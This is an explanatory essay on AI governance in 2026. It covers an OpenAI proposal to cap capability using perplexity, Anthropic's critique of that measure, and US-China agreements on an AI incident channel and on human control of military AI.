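AI companies could also agree on limits without waiting for governments. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

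They suggested measuring AI by its perplexity, which indicates how well it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower figure usually means a more capable model, and laboratories can calculate it cheaply.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, the limit might restrain the skill that is easiest to measure while a company's model became much better at more dangerous ones, such as carrying out long tasks.

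A better measure could reduce the risk of unsafe AGI by protecting careful companies from being overtaken by careless ones. The effect on the risk of war depends on which companies join. If only American companies joined, the limits would work like a unilateral slowdown, and their effect on deterrence would be just as uncertain. If Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI also joined, each government would have less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough by the other. But someone would have to check the results, and the companies can't inspect each other's secret projects. Still, it is encouraging that two fierce competitors are discussing how to measure a limit.

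### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have made more progress on communication than on limits. Negotiators discussed AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Wu (2026) reports for the Associated Press that at the summit the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the name doesn't show that either man expects a machine more intelligent than people.

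In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

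If it works, the incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and the military memorandum could do the same for a collision at sea. The promise about human control addresses the danger of a weapon starting a fight on its own. All three could make war slightly less likely, even if neither side changes its plans for Taiwan.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that days before the Shenzhen summit, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Udinmwen (2026) similarly complains that neither government has explained how it will carry out the promise to keep humans in charge of military AI. A promise about "major" actions may also leave out a ship's defences, which could start a crisis just as easily.

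The talks do very little about unsafe AGI. Sharing test methods might help developers find dangerous behaviour earlier, but an alert comes only after something has gone wrong, and nothing in the agreements slows development. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position requires little sacrifice from China, which is behind and would gain from an American slowdown.

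The competition also continued during the talks. Three days before the two leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The chip limits may slow Chinese AI, but they also confirm Beijing's fear that Washington intends to stay ahead.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could at least decide who answers an alert and how quickly, since neither country would lose ground in the race by doing so. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would reduce both dangers far more, but each leader would first have to believe that the other wanted one.
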